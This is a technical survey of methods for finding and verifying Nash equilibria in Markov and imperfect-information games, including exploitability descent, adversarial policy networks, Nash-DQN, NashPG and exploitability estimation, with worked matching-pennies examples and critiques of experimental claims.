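In each state of a Markov game, the players choose actions simultaneously and receive rewards. Their actions and chance together determine the next state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, which is equivalent to the game ending after each step with probability 1 − γ. Farina (2024) recounts in *Markov (aka stochastic) games* that Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 to extend the Markov decision process from one agent to several.

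If all players but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because the others' behaviour becomes part of the environment. The player can find a best response by dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that may follow it. If the states are too numerous to list, or their transition probabilities are unknown, a reinforcement-learning agent can learn an approximate best response by playing the game many times. Either way, each move of the generator requires solving a planning or learning problem for every player, whereas a one-shot game required only a pass through a table.

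Extensive-form games also cover hidden information. The game is a tree in which players and chance take turns moving. An information set groups the positions that a player cannot tell apart, such as all the deals in which the player holds a king and the betting has gone the same way. The player must choose each move with the same probability at every position in an information set.

Dynamic programming cannot find an equilibrium of a game like poker, as Lockhart and colleagues point out, because the value of a bet depends on which hands the opponent would have played up to this point, and therefore on the opponent's policy earlier in the game. If the opponent's policy is fixed, a program can compute the probability of each hand with Bayes' rule and find a best response by working through the game tree.

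A program can turn a Markov game into a tree, but the tree is usually much larger. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) explains that a state in a Markov game can be reached from many others, whereas a tree needs a separate node for every history. If the state is just the round number, ten rounds of matching pennies have ten states but 4¹⁰ (more than a million) complete histories.

### How a player can get stuck

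Suppose that player 1 may decline to play matching pennies, in which case both players get 0. Player 1 accepts with probability *r* and, after accepting, shows heads with probability (1 + *p*)/2 as before. Player 1's expected payoff is *rpq*, which is not jointly concave in *r* and *p* because it contains their product.

Let *q* be 0.2, so that player 1 should accept and always show heads, for a payoff of 0.2. Gradient ascent does not move from the policy *r* = 0 and *p* = −0.5. Raising *r* would lower the payoff, because player 1 would mostly show tails, and changing *p* has no effect, because player 1 never plays. An adversary that searched for deviations by gradient ascent would therefore find no gain for player 1.

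The generator has a similar problem. The exploitability of this game is |*q*| + |*rp*|. When *q* = 0, it is zero at *r* = 0, *p* = 1 and at *r* = 1, *p* = 0, but 0.25 halfway between them. Exploitability was convex in the original matching pennies, and adding one decision makes it nonconvex.

### The sequence form

For trees, a change of variables removes this difficulty. Let *h* be the probability that player 1 accepts and shows heads, and *t* the probability that they accept and show tails. The payoff is (*h* − *t*)*q*, which is linear in *h* and *t*. A player who always declines has *h* = *t* = 0, and ascent from there raises *h* at once. Exploitability becomes |*q*| + |*h* − *t*|, which is convex.

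The general version is the sequence form. It assigns each sequence of a player's own actions a number, the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses them. The numbers must be non-negative, and at each information set, the numbers for the sequences that continue from it must add up to the number for the sequence that led there, just as *h* + *t* must equal *r*. These conditions are linear, so a player's possible strategies form a polytope. The probability of each ending contains one factor from each player's list, so a player's expected payoff is linear in their own list when the others' lists are fixed. A best response is therefore the solution of a linear program.

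The sequence form is also compact. Ganzfried counts 4*d* information sets and 8*d* action sequences per player in three-player Kuhn poker with *d* cards. With five cards, each player has 20 information sets with two actions each, and so 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to choose an action at every one. A payoff table covering every combination of the three players' choices would have about 10¹⁸ entries per player, while the sequence form needs 40 numbers per player.

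In two-player zero-sum games, the sequence form makes exploitability convex, and linear programming can find an equilibrium if the tree fits in memory. As in one-shot games, with three or more players the adversary's problem is still linear but the generator's is not convex. The method assumes perfect recall, meaning players never forget what they have observed.

### Exploitability descent

Lockhart and colleagues keep the probabilities at each information set as their variables. Each iteration of exploitability descent has two parts:

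1. Compute a best response to each player's current policy.
2. For each player, evaluate every action at every information set against the opponent's best response, and shift probability towards the actions that do better.

In matching pennies at (0.4, 0.2), player 1 trains against player 2's best response, *q*′ = −1, and lowers *p*, while player 2 trains against player 1's best response, *p*′ = 1, and lowers *q*. Both players therefore move as they would if they were descending |*p*| + |*q*|, the sum of their gains from switching to a best response. The same holds in any two-player zero-sum game, because the players' current payoffs cancel in that sum.

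For Markov games and games without hidden information, the method is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum of each player's worst-case payoff. Lockhart and colleagues prove that this optimum is an equilibrium if the policy is stored as a table and every policy visits every state with nonzero probability. The game with the option to decline violates the second condition, since a player who declines never reaches the coins.

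In games with hidden information, the program must choose how to weight the values of the actions. The ordinary value weights each position in an information set by the probability of reaching it, then divides by the probability of reaching the set. If the opponent never plays into that part of the game, this means dividing zero by zero. Counterfactual values, taken from counterfactual regret minimization, weight each position by the probability that the opponent and chance allow it, and skip the division. If the program uses counterfactual values, shrinks its step sizes as 1/√*t* and projects each updated policy back onto valid probabilities, some policy among the first *T* is close to an equilibrium policy, with an error of order 1/√*T*. The program can identify that policy because it already computes best responses. Fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization have guarantees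 only for the average policy, which is awkward to extract from a series of neural networks.

The bound is loose. Two-player Kuhn poker has six information sets per player, two actions at each, and payoffs between −2 and 2. The bound on the error is then about 396/√*T*, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take on the order of a billion iterations.

The experiments used two-player versions of four small games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker (two betting rounds and six cards), Liar's Dice with one die each, and Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids. They used a softmax to keep the probabilities valid, and this version of the method has no finite-time bound. With a table for the policy, the method converged about as fast as fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization. With a neural network, progress was more erratic. In two of the four games, though, the network became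 less exploitable than any of the tables after the same number of iterations, probably because what it learned in one situation helped it in similar ones.

In Leduc poker, the network brought the sum of gains to 0.08 after 100,000 iterations, while neural fictitious self-play had needed about a million. Lockhart and colleagues say the comparison is uneven because the older method learns from sampled games, while theirs used exact best responses and evaluated the network in every state at every step. This is feasible in Leduc poker, which has only 936 information sets, but would not be in full-scale poker.

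### Projected exploitability descent

Ganzfried's method for three or more players builds on a method for one-shot games from *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). That method minimises NashD, the sum of the players' gains from deviating. Each player has one unrestricted parameter per action, and a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities. At every step the program finds each player's best action, holds it fixed and moves the parameters down the gradient of the resulting sum. According to Ganzfried, the method clearly beat fictitious play and regret matching on random games and on games from the GAMUT library.

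A softmax needs no projection, but its output changes slowly when one action has nearly all the probability. In matching pennies with parameters θ₁ for heads and θ₂ for tails, *p* = tanh((θ₁ − θ₂)/2). At *p* = 0.98, changing one parameter by 0.1 moves *p* by only about 0.002. The larger problem for sequential games is that the method needs a parameter for each complete plan of play, and five-card Kuhn poker has about a million plans per player.

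Projected exploitability descent works on the sequence form instead. Each iteration solves a linear program for each player's best response, holds the responses fixed, takes a step down the gradient of the sum of gains, and moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the linear conditions. In the game with the option to decline, if the method starts from *h* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.1 and player 2 shows heads with probability 0.6, then *q* = 0.2 and the exploitability is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A step of 0.05 gives *h* = 0.45 and *t* = 0.15 and lowers player 2's probability of heads to 0.55, so the exploitability falls to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The new point already satisfies the linear conditions, so this step needs no projection.

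Ganzfried ran all the methods on three-player Kuhn poker for 20,000 iterations, starting from uniform strategies. The step size for the new method fell by 5% every 200 iterations, from 0.05 to about 0.0003. With five cards, the largest single gain was 0.0016 after minimising the sum of gains and 0.0236, nearly 15 times as high, after minimising the largest gain directly.

On the same game, counterfactual regret minimization did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then got much worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but oscillated. Projected exploitability descent started slowly but improved almost steadily. It finished about level with fictitious play on the largest gain and well ahead on the sum of the gains, and it took less time in Ganzfried's implementation. With six cards, both older methods stayed ahead of projected exploitability descent throughout.

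Ganzfried therefore tried a hybrid that runs one of the older methods for 100, 500 or 1,000 iterations, then starts projected exploitability descent from the least exploitable profile found. Starting with 1,000 iterations of fictitious play worked best, bringing both the largest gain and the sum well below 0.0001. This is probably because fictitious play finds a good region, which the descent then refines.

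The evidence comes from two sizes of one very small game, each tested from a single kind of starting point. The sequence form of three-player Leduc poker is already too large to store explicitly, so a larger test would need a different representation.

### Policy networks for Markov pseudo-games

Goktas and colleagues apply the generator and adversary to Markov pseudo-games, in which the state changes and a player's allowed actions depend on the current state and on the other players' actions. They distinguish a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching policy at the start of the game, from a generalised Markov perfect equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching from any state onwards. The game with the option to decline shows the difference. If player 1 always declines but would always show heads if the game reached the coins, and player 2 would toss a fair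 coin, neither can gain by switching policy at the start. But if the game did reach the coins, player 2 could gain 1 by always showing tails.

A Markov perfect equilibrium in deterministic policies provably exists if payoffs and limits satisfy standard concavity and continuity conditions and the class of policies contains best responses. For many Markov games with continuous actions, earlier proofs covered only randomised policies.

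The generator network takes a state and returns every player's action. The adversary takes the state and those actions and returns a deviation for each player. Both networks are designed to keep their outputs within the limits. To estimate the total gain from deviating, the program simulates the game once with all players following the generator, then once more for each player with only that player following the adversary, which makes 12 simulations for 11 players. It then updates both networks simultaneously, with separate step sizes. The simulator must be differentiable so that the program can trace an action's effect through later states to the rewards.

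The guarantee requires four conditions:

- The networks can only output allowed actions.
- The rewards, the transition probabilities and the networks are twice continuously differentiable.
- The class of policies contains every improvement on its own members, and the value of the players' actions is concave in the adversary's parameters.
- The starting states cover the states that equilibrium play visits.

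The last condition deals with the trap described above. Suppose that one game in ten starts at the coins, with *q* = 0.2. Player 1's payoff is then (0.1 + 0.9*r*)*pq*. At *r* = 0 and *p* = −0.5, the slope in *p* is 0.02, so ascent raises *p* until it is positive and then raises *r*. Ascent can now reach the best response, although the payoff is still not concave. If only one game in a thousand started at the coins, the slope would be a hundred times smaller. The bound on training time therefore grows with a mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all states, of how much equilibrium play visits a state to how often games start there.

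Under these conditions, the algorithm takes a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and the smoothness and mismatch constants. One of the policies it produces along the way is close to a point where the slope of exploitability is at most ε. As in the one-shot case, that point need not be an equilibrium, and Goktas and colleagues call the conclusion relatively weak.

Extending the result from the start of the game to all states requires more accurate training. The factor between the two slopes includes 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. To guarantee a slope of 0.01 from every state, training would have to reach a slope of one millionth at the start, even with perfect coverage. A network with hidden layers also generally does not meet the condition on the adversary.

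### Economies with saving and uncertainty

The main application is an economy that goes on indefinitely. In each period, consumers buy goods and assets, and the assets pay out goods in the next period. The payout depends on the state of the world, so an asset can insure against a bad harvest. A price-setter chooses the prices of goods and assets and earns the value of the excess demand, as in Arrow and Debreu's game. If there are fewer assets than states of the world, consumers cannot insure against every event separately, and economists call the market incomplete.

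The solution is a recursive Radner equilibrium, in which prices and purchases depend only on the current state, each consumer does as well as possible from every state at those prices, and the markets for goods and assets clear. Goktas and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists with many consumers, goods and assets, whereas earlier proofs for recursive equilibria allowed only one consumer, one good or one asset. They argue that these equilibria are exactly the Markov perfect equilibria of the corresponding pseudo-game.

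As printed, the game does not support this claim. It limits each consumer to what the others leave over, as well as to the consumer's budget. If nobody trades, no consumer can buy more of any good, because the others hold the rest, and selling an asset would raise money the consumer cannot spend. The price-setter earns zero at any prices. So not trading is an equilibrium, even if one consumer has only apples, another has only pears and both want some of each. Arrow and Debreu's original construction avoids this because only the budget limits a consumer.

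The experiments covered economies with 10 consumers, 10 goods, one asset and five states of the world, with linear, Cobb–Douglas or Leontief tastes. The team compared its generative adversarial policy networks with the neural projection method, a standard method in macroeconomics that trains a network to satisfy the equations that describe an equilibrium. The team used the same architecture for both methods and tuned each by grid search. It measured violations of those equations, the error in the consumers' estimates of future value, and exploitability.

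The projection method did well on the measures it minimises but less well when transitions were random. The adversarial networks reduced all three measures in every economy, including those with Leontief preferences, which violate the smoothness condition. Because the equations describe the market equilibrium, the first measure would probably have detected a solution without trade. In economies with 20 consumers, 20 goods, five assets and 10 states, exploitability still came close to zero, but training was less stable and more sensitive to learning rates.

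Some of the reported behaviour does not quite fit an exact equilibrium. With Cobb–Douglas tastes, consumers on average spent 88 to 90% of their wealth on goods and held positive amounts of the asset. But in equilibrium one consumer's purchase of the asset is another's sale, so consumers as a group spend the full value of their endowments on goods. Unless rich and poor consumers spent very different shares of their wealth, the asset market had not fully cleared.

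### Training an exploiter beside the main agent

Another way to solve two-player zero-sum Markov games is to learn the values of actions and solve a small game in each state. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called Nash-DQN. A network estimates the total reward player 1 can expect from each pair of actions in each state if both players play the equilibrium afterwards. The training target is the immediate reward plus the discounted equilibrium value of the next state.

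Suppose that in matching pennies two heads also lead to a state worth 2 to player 1, with γ = 0.5. Player 1's payoff table then has 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for two heads, 1 for two tails and −1 when the coins differ. At the equilibrium of this table, each player shows heads with probability 0.4, and player 1's expected payoff is 0.2. This is the current state's value, which is used to compute the values of the states before it.

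In the variant Nash-DQN-Exploiter, a second network estimates the value of each action for an opponent who exploits the main agent's current policy. During training, the main agent plays against this exploiter instead of its own equilibrium partner. The exploiter has less influence than the adversary in a generator–adversary solver. It determines which states the main agent meets, but the main agent's update rule stays the same and does not perform gradient descent on any measure of exploitability.

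*The Power of Exploiter* proves that, for a broad class of games, training against an exploiter finds an equilibrium policy from a number of samples that does not depend on the number of states. The proof covers an algorithm that chooses optimistic estimates within carefully constructed bounds. The algorithm needs few samples, but no one knows an efficient way to compute its choices.

Ding and colleagues tested both variants on five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, with 50,000 training episodes of at most 300 steps. They scored each finished policy by training a new opponent against it and recording that opponent's best average reward, so lower scores are better. Because the games are symmetric, a policy that nobody can exploit would score zero against a perfect opponent. The table gives the results for the best-performing model of each method.

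| Game | Best of four older methods | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN-Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 27.63 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 2.61 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 3.59 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 2.87 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.32 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

The version without an exploiter did better in five of the six games. In Boxing, the exploiter version did worse even than neural fictitious self-play. On randomly generated games, the exploiter version was slightly ahead in the smaller one and slightly behind in the larger. An exploiter that learns alongside the main agent has a sound theoretical basis, but it brought little benefit in these tests. Scores far below zero also show that the test opponents were weak, since an opponent could average zero by copying the policy it faces.

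In Boxing, ordinary self-play sometimes produced an agent that stayed in a corner. This works against opponents that never look there, but the new opponent soon learned to find the agent and won by a wide margin. The methods are meant to avoid strategies that can be exploited like this. The Nash-DQN agents approached their opponents and fought.

The method depends on each state having a single equilibrium value, which holds for two-player zero-sum games. In a general-sum game such as chicken, the table for one state can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the values of earlier states would depend on which equilibrium the solver returned. Solving a small game for every update and every move also takes a lot of computation.

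### Regularised self-play without an adversary

The final alternative uses no exploiter. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train the two players against each other and penalise the distance between each policy and a fixed reference policy, as Kubíček and colleagues do with their magnet. When the policies settle, they become the new reference and training repeats.

Matching pennies with a squared-distance penalty of strength *α* shows why this works. From the reference (ρ₁, ρ₂), the players settle where *p* = ρ₁ + *q*/*α* and *q* = ρ₂ − *p*/*α*. Each round therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by *α*²/(1 + *α*²). With *α* = 1, the reference (0.4, 0.2) leads to (0.3, −0.1), and the squared distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A stronger penalty makes each round easier to solve but slows progress. With *α* = 3, each round removes only a tenth of the squared distance.

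Yu and colleagues prove a general version for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. If each round is solved exactly, and some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, every round brings the players strictly closer to that equilibrium, and the sequence converges to an equilibrium. The proof uses probabilities over complete plans of play, but large games have too many plans for this to be practical. NashPG, the practical version, applies the penalty at each information set that comes up in sampled games, stops each round after a fixed number of updates and uses an off-the-shelf reinforcement-learning method. The proof does not cover these shortcuts, so NashPG has no guarantee, but its code differs from ordinary self-play by only about 20 lines.

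In Kuhn and Leduc poker, exploitability was lowest at moderate penalties. Weak penalties left training noisy, and strong ones made it too slow for the fixed budget. All later tests used *α* = 0.2. On Leduc poker, and on hidden-move versions of Hex and noughts and crosses that each have more than 20 million information sets, NashPG's exploitability was as low as or lower than that of four other methods that learn from sampled play. In Kuhn poker it was comparable to theirs.

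Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute in Liar's Dice with five dice each, Battleship and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, so the evaluation also included matches between the methods. NashPG had a positive average payoff against all four other methods, although its lead over magnetic mirror descent, which keeps its regularisation fixed, was within the noise in Liar's Dice and Battleship. In poker, it won an average of 0.111 per game against magnetic mirror descent, with a standard deviation of 0.023 across five runs.

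A further experiment suggests that much of NashPG's advantage came from its learning algorithm. R-NaD, an earlier method with the same scheme of moving references, did much worse than NashPG in the larger games. Replacing R-NaD's update rule with proximal policy optimisation, which NashPG uses, removed most of the gap. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, though, the replacement could make R-NaD worse.

NashPG avoids best responses during training, so it can run in games where computing or learning one at every step would be far too slow. Its convergence argument depends on the game being two-player and zero-sum. Yu and colleagues leave other games, where the method would also have to select among several equilibria, to future work. Exploitability remains a valid objective in those games, so the methods for Ganzfried's three-player poker and the Markov economies still use best responses or a trained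 adversary.

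## Checking that the result is an equilibrium

A generator can finish training with a loss close to zero and still be far from an equilibrium, because the loss is only a lower bound on exploitability. In matching pennies, the profile (0.4, 0.2) has an exploitability of 0.6. If the adversary's answers shrink from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.1 and −0.1, the loss falls from 0.3 to 0.06, although the profile has not changed. An adversary with both signs wrong gives a negative loss.

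A rising loss is just as ambiguous, because the adversary may simply have improved. The finished profile therefore needs a separate test.

### Exact best responses

In a small enough game, one can test for equilibrium by computing each player's exact best response and adding up the players' gains from switching to it. Yu and colleagues did this even for hidden-move versions of Hex and noughts and crosses. Their program looks up the trained network's action probabilities at each of the more than 20 million information sets, stores them in a table and finds the best response to that table by dynamic programming.

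If payoffs are concave in each player's own action, the search can also give an upper bound on the maximum payoff, which a learned adversary does not provide. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the slope at the point reached limits how much higher the maximum can be. In the Cournot example, suppose the rival produces 0.4 and the search has reached an output of 0.299, where the profit is 0.0900 and its slope is 0.002. Output can rise by at most 0.701, so the maximum profit is at most 0.0900 + 0.002 × 0.701 = 0.0914.

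### Training a fresh adversary

In larger games, the standard test is to train new adversaries against the finished profile. The old adversary is a poor judge because the generator has spent all of training removing the gains that this adversary can find. Any gains that remain are likely to be ones it misses. The procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the profile, so that each player's search for a deviation has a fixed target.
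2. Train a new adversary for each player, starting from random weights.
3. Repeat this with several random seeds and with growing budgets, and with more than one type of adversary if possible.
4. Keep the highest gain found for each player, or zero if all the estimates are negative, and add up the results.
5. Play new games with the best deviations and measure their gains again.
6. Stop when larger budgets no longer raise the total.

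Step 4 still gives a lower bound when the players' best deviations come from different runs, because exploitability maximizes over each player's deviations separately. Step 5 matters when the payoffs come from sampled games. Suppose 20 adversaries all have a true gain of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The highest estimate will be about 0.04 on average. Small gains also take many games to measure. In matching pennies, where each round pays 1 or −1, a standard error of 0.005 requires about 40,000 rounds.

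The frozen profile (0.4, 0.2) is an example of checking with growing budgets. An adversary that starts at *p*′ = *q*′ = 0 and uses gradient steps of size 0.1 raises *p*′ by 0.02 and lowers *q*′ by 0.04 at each step. Its estimate is 0.2 after 10 steps, 0.5 after 25 and 0.6 after 50, and is still 0.6 after 100.

The adversary's gain can also level off below its true maximum. If the frozen player 1 always declines to play matching pennies and *q* = 0.2, a search that starts from *r* = 0 can stay stuck there whatever its budget, while one that starts from *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2 finds the full gain of 0.2. The test therefore needs several seeds. It also helps to run the same adversary against a profile with a known weakness, such as an early checkpoint. If the adversary cannot find that weakness, its failure to exploit the final profile is little evidence that the profile is an equilibrium.

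### How much a learned best response finds

*Approximate exploitability* introduced the general form of this test in 2020, for two-player zero-sum games. It generalises local best response, a poker test that looks a short way ahead and estimates the rest with a hand-written rule. The newer exploiter instead uses a learned neural network to guide a tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move. During the search, the exploiter can look up the frozen policy's action probabilities and use them to calculate how likely each hidden hand is. It does not see the actual hand, since a real best response could not depend on it.

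The team tested the exploiter on policies whose true exploitability they could calculate. The gains in the table are summed over both players. The poker game is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with four betting options, and its gains are in big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per game.

| Game | Frozen policy | Exploiter | True gain | Gain found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | random | table | 4.74 | 4.72 | 99.6% |
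| Leduc poker | random | network | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | trained agent | network | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | random | table | 1.56 | 1.52 | 97% |
| Liar's Dice | random | network | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | trained agent | network | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Texas hold'em | always folds | network | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Texas hold'em | always calls | network | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
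| Texas hold'em | random | network | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

The exploiter missed almost a third of the gain against a player who always calls, even though that weakness is very simple. Local best response found 99% of that gain, because its rule is based on the assumption that the opponent will call, but it found only 65% of the gain against the random player. Taking the better of the two results for each policy recovers at least 98.9% of the gain in all three poker tests, which is a good reason to use different types of adversary.

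All the policies in the table are very weak. Even the trained agents were slightly more exploitable than random play. Near an equilibrium, the gains from deviating are much smaller and probably harder to find, so these percentages may not hold for a good profile.

The chess experiment shows how the test can fail. The exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. The agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above its fifth level, so it probably still had weaknesses. The team thinks the exploiter failed because it never won a game at the start and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest starting the exploiter from a network that has already learned from the agent's games against itself.

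In Go, the same method succeeded against a much stronger agent, which had won all its games against two established Go programs. The exploiter steered the game towards positions where the agent misjudged the final score. Under the computer rules, dead stones stayed on the board and counted, so the agent passed when it wrongly evaluated its position as won, and lost. The more search the agent used, the longer the exploiter took to learn this strategy. The training time gives information that exploitability doesn't, because a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

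The results also show why matches against other players are no substitute for computing a best response. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 per game against the trained agent, only about 30% of what a best response could have won. Equilibrium strategies are hard to exploit, but they are not designed to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In rock paper scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

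A learned best response also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, compared with 30 microseconds for the exact calculation, and the large games needed 68 specialised processors for a day. The method works only if there are few enough possible hidden hands for the program to list them all.

### Two recent uses

For Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em, Yu and colleagues trained a new exploiter with proximal policy optimisation at each checkpoint. Each exploiter had the same network design as the policy it attacked and received 10,000 updates, or about 41 million steps of play. The policies had received up to 250,000 updates.

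Using the same budget for every method makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the gap between estimated and true exploitability may still differ between methods. A policy whose flaws are hard for an exploiter to learn will look better than an equally exploitable one with obvious flaws. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is a lower bound and compare it with the results of direct matches, which gave broadly the same ranking. They average results over five seeds, which is appropriate for describing a training method, but a user testing one finished profile should take the highest gain that any exploiter finds.

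In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and the players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands. When all the other players challenge a bid, the bidder wins one unit from each of them if the bid is correct and otherwise pays each of them one unit.

In the three-player game, a separate exploiter for each seat trained for a million steps against two frozen copies of Solly. The exploiters used deep Q-learning, in which a network learns the value of each action. They earned about 1.0 per round against a Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against later versions. A player who won every round with a correct bid would earn 2. The results were similar in all three seats, and an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large did no better.

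Three copies of Solly earn zero in total when they play each other, so the gains in the three seats add up to about 0.75 per round. This is a lower bound on exploitability when exploitability is defined as the sum of the players' gains. Solly nevertheless won an average of 0.17 per hand, with a standard error of 0.15, in 100 hands against two former Wall Street traders with decades of experience at the game. A small network thus found a weakness that those 100 hands did not reveal.

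The exploiter should also play against the exact policy that people will use. During play, Solly sets action probabilities below 3% to zero and rounds the rest to a grid of 32 values. In matching pennies, rounding a probability to the nearest multiple of 1/32 can move *p* by up to 0.03 and raise exploitability by the same amount.

### Estimating exploitability from recorded games

Sometimes nobody can run new games, because the players are people or firms and the only evidence is a record of past play. Abe and Kaneko (2021) developed estimates of exploitability from such records in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*.

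Suppose the record contains 1,000 rounds of matching pennies at (0.4, 0.2). Player 1 shows heads in about 700 of them. Player 1's average payoff in those rounds, about 0.2, estimates what player 1 would earn by always showing heads. To evaluate a different profile, the program weights each round by its probability under the new profile divided by its probability under the old one. For the profile (0, 0), a round with two tails has a weight of 0.25/0.12, or about 2.1.

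In games with many steps, the weights from each step are multiplied together. If both players showed tails in all ten rounds of a game made up of such rounds, its weight would be about 1,500, so one rare game could dominate the estimate. Abe and Kaneko therefore combine the weights with a model of each action's value, fitted to the record. The model supplies the main estimate, and the weights only correct its errors. Under their assumptions, the error in the estimated exploitability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* recorded games.

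They tested this on two rounds of rock paper scissors, where the result of the first round sets the payoffs of the second. The typical error of one combined estimator fell from 8.98 with 250 recorded games to 4.33 with 1,000. With weights alone, the error fell from 36.6 to 15.5. In a single round, the combined estimator's error was 0.0036 with 250 games and about a billionth with 1,000, probably because the payoffs there are fixed and the fitted model soon becomes exact.

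The record must contain every action that the profile or a deviation might use. If player 1 always showed heads, there is no evidence of what tails would earn. The search for best responses also misses any better response outside the chosen class of policies. Unlike a gain measured in new games, the estimated gain from deviating can be too high, because the search favours policies whose value the data happen to overstate.

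### Reading the number

Exploitability is in the same units as the payoffs, so its size means little without the stakes. In matching pennies for stakes of 0.01, the profile (1, 1), where both players always show heads, has an exploitability of only 0.02, which is the highest value possible in that game.

Normalised exploitability removes this problem. The average exploitability over all profiles is 0.01 in the low-stakes game, so (1, 1) scores 2. However, the average depends on which profiles the game allows. If the players of ordinary matching pennies could choose any number from −10 to 10, with the payoff still *pq*, the exploitability of (0.4, 0.2) would rise from 0.6 to 6. The average would rise from 1 to 100, so the same profile's normalised score would fall from 0.6 to 0.06.

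A low normalised score also does not justify the conclusion in *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* that a profile beats 99% of the others in exchange economies, or 99.5% in the emissions game. Suppose half the profiles score 0.004 and the other half 1.996. The average is 1, as it must be, and a profile that scores 0.005 beats only half of the others. If the worst profile is 100 times as exploitable as the average one, a score of 0.005 guarantees only that the profile beats about 1% of the others.

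The claim is probably still true. In matching pennies, a score of 0.005 beats more than 99.99% of profiles, because exploitability is that low only in a tiny region around the equilibrium. But beating 99% of random profiles is an easy test, since the profile (0.1, 0) beats 99.5% of them even though player 2 could still gain 0.1 per round. The test gets easier as the number of choices grows. In ten separate games of matching pennies, a set of strategies with half the average exploitability beats more than 99.99% of random ones. The score of 0.005 is therefore stronger evidence than the percentile.

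A user can estimate the percentage of profiles that are more exploitable than the solver's output by drawing random profiles and computing their exploitability. If 300 independent random profiles are all more exploitable than the output, the user can be 95% confident that the output is less exploitable than at least 99% of profiles.

An evaluation of one generator on many games should report the highest exploitabilities as well as the average. An average exploitability of 0.01 over 100 games could mean that every game is nearly solved, or that 99 are solved exactly and one has an exploitability of 1.

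### Finding the cause of a failure

If the check fails, comparing the training loss with the fresh adversary's result helps narrow down the cause. If the loss is low but the fresh adversary finds large gains, the problem is the training adversary. If both are high, the generator is stuck or has not finished training. For a generator that handles many games, running the same test on training games and unseen games shows whether it has learned a general rule.

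The test should also run at several points in training. Yu and colleagues tried to reach an exact equilibrium of Kuhn poker with another regularised method by gradually lowering the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference, from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001. Exploitability fell at first but rose again once the penalty was weak, even when they also reduced the learning rate. A user who had kept earlier checkpoints could go back to the least exploitable one.

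The table lists common symptoms and what to try. Some remedies come from the methods in earlier sections. The advice to turn off momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, comes from Dewey and colleagues, who turned it off to prevent cycling.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The profile circles or the loss keeps swinging | both sides step at once, or the optimiser's momentum carries them past each other | extragradient steps; more adversary steps for each generator step; shrinking generator steps; no momentum |
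| The loss is near or below zero, but a fresh adversary finds large gains | the adversary has collapsed to a few fixed answers or lags behind the generator | a warm-up for the adversary; more adversary steps or a higher learning rate; an ensemble of responses |
| The loss and the fresh adversary's result both stall well above zero | the generator is at a stationary point that is not an equilibrium | restarts from other profiles; a start from another method's best profile |
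| Gradients suddenly become very large | players' limits move with the profile, or one extreme game dominates the batch | an adversary with smooth outputs; deviations from the jointly feasible set; a cap on the gradient's length |
| Exploitability is low on training games but high on unseen ones | there are too few training games, or the unseen games lie outside their range | more games; a wider range; a standard solver that starts from the network's output |
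| Exploitability falls, then rises late in training | the penalty has become too weak to control noisy gradients | a fixed penalty with a moving reference; regular checkpoints |
| A fresh adversary finds no gain with any budget | the profile is good, or the adversary never receives a useful learning signal | a trial against a profile with a known weakness; a start from a network trained on the agent's own games |
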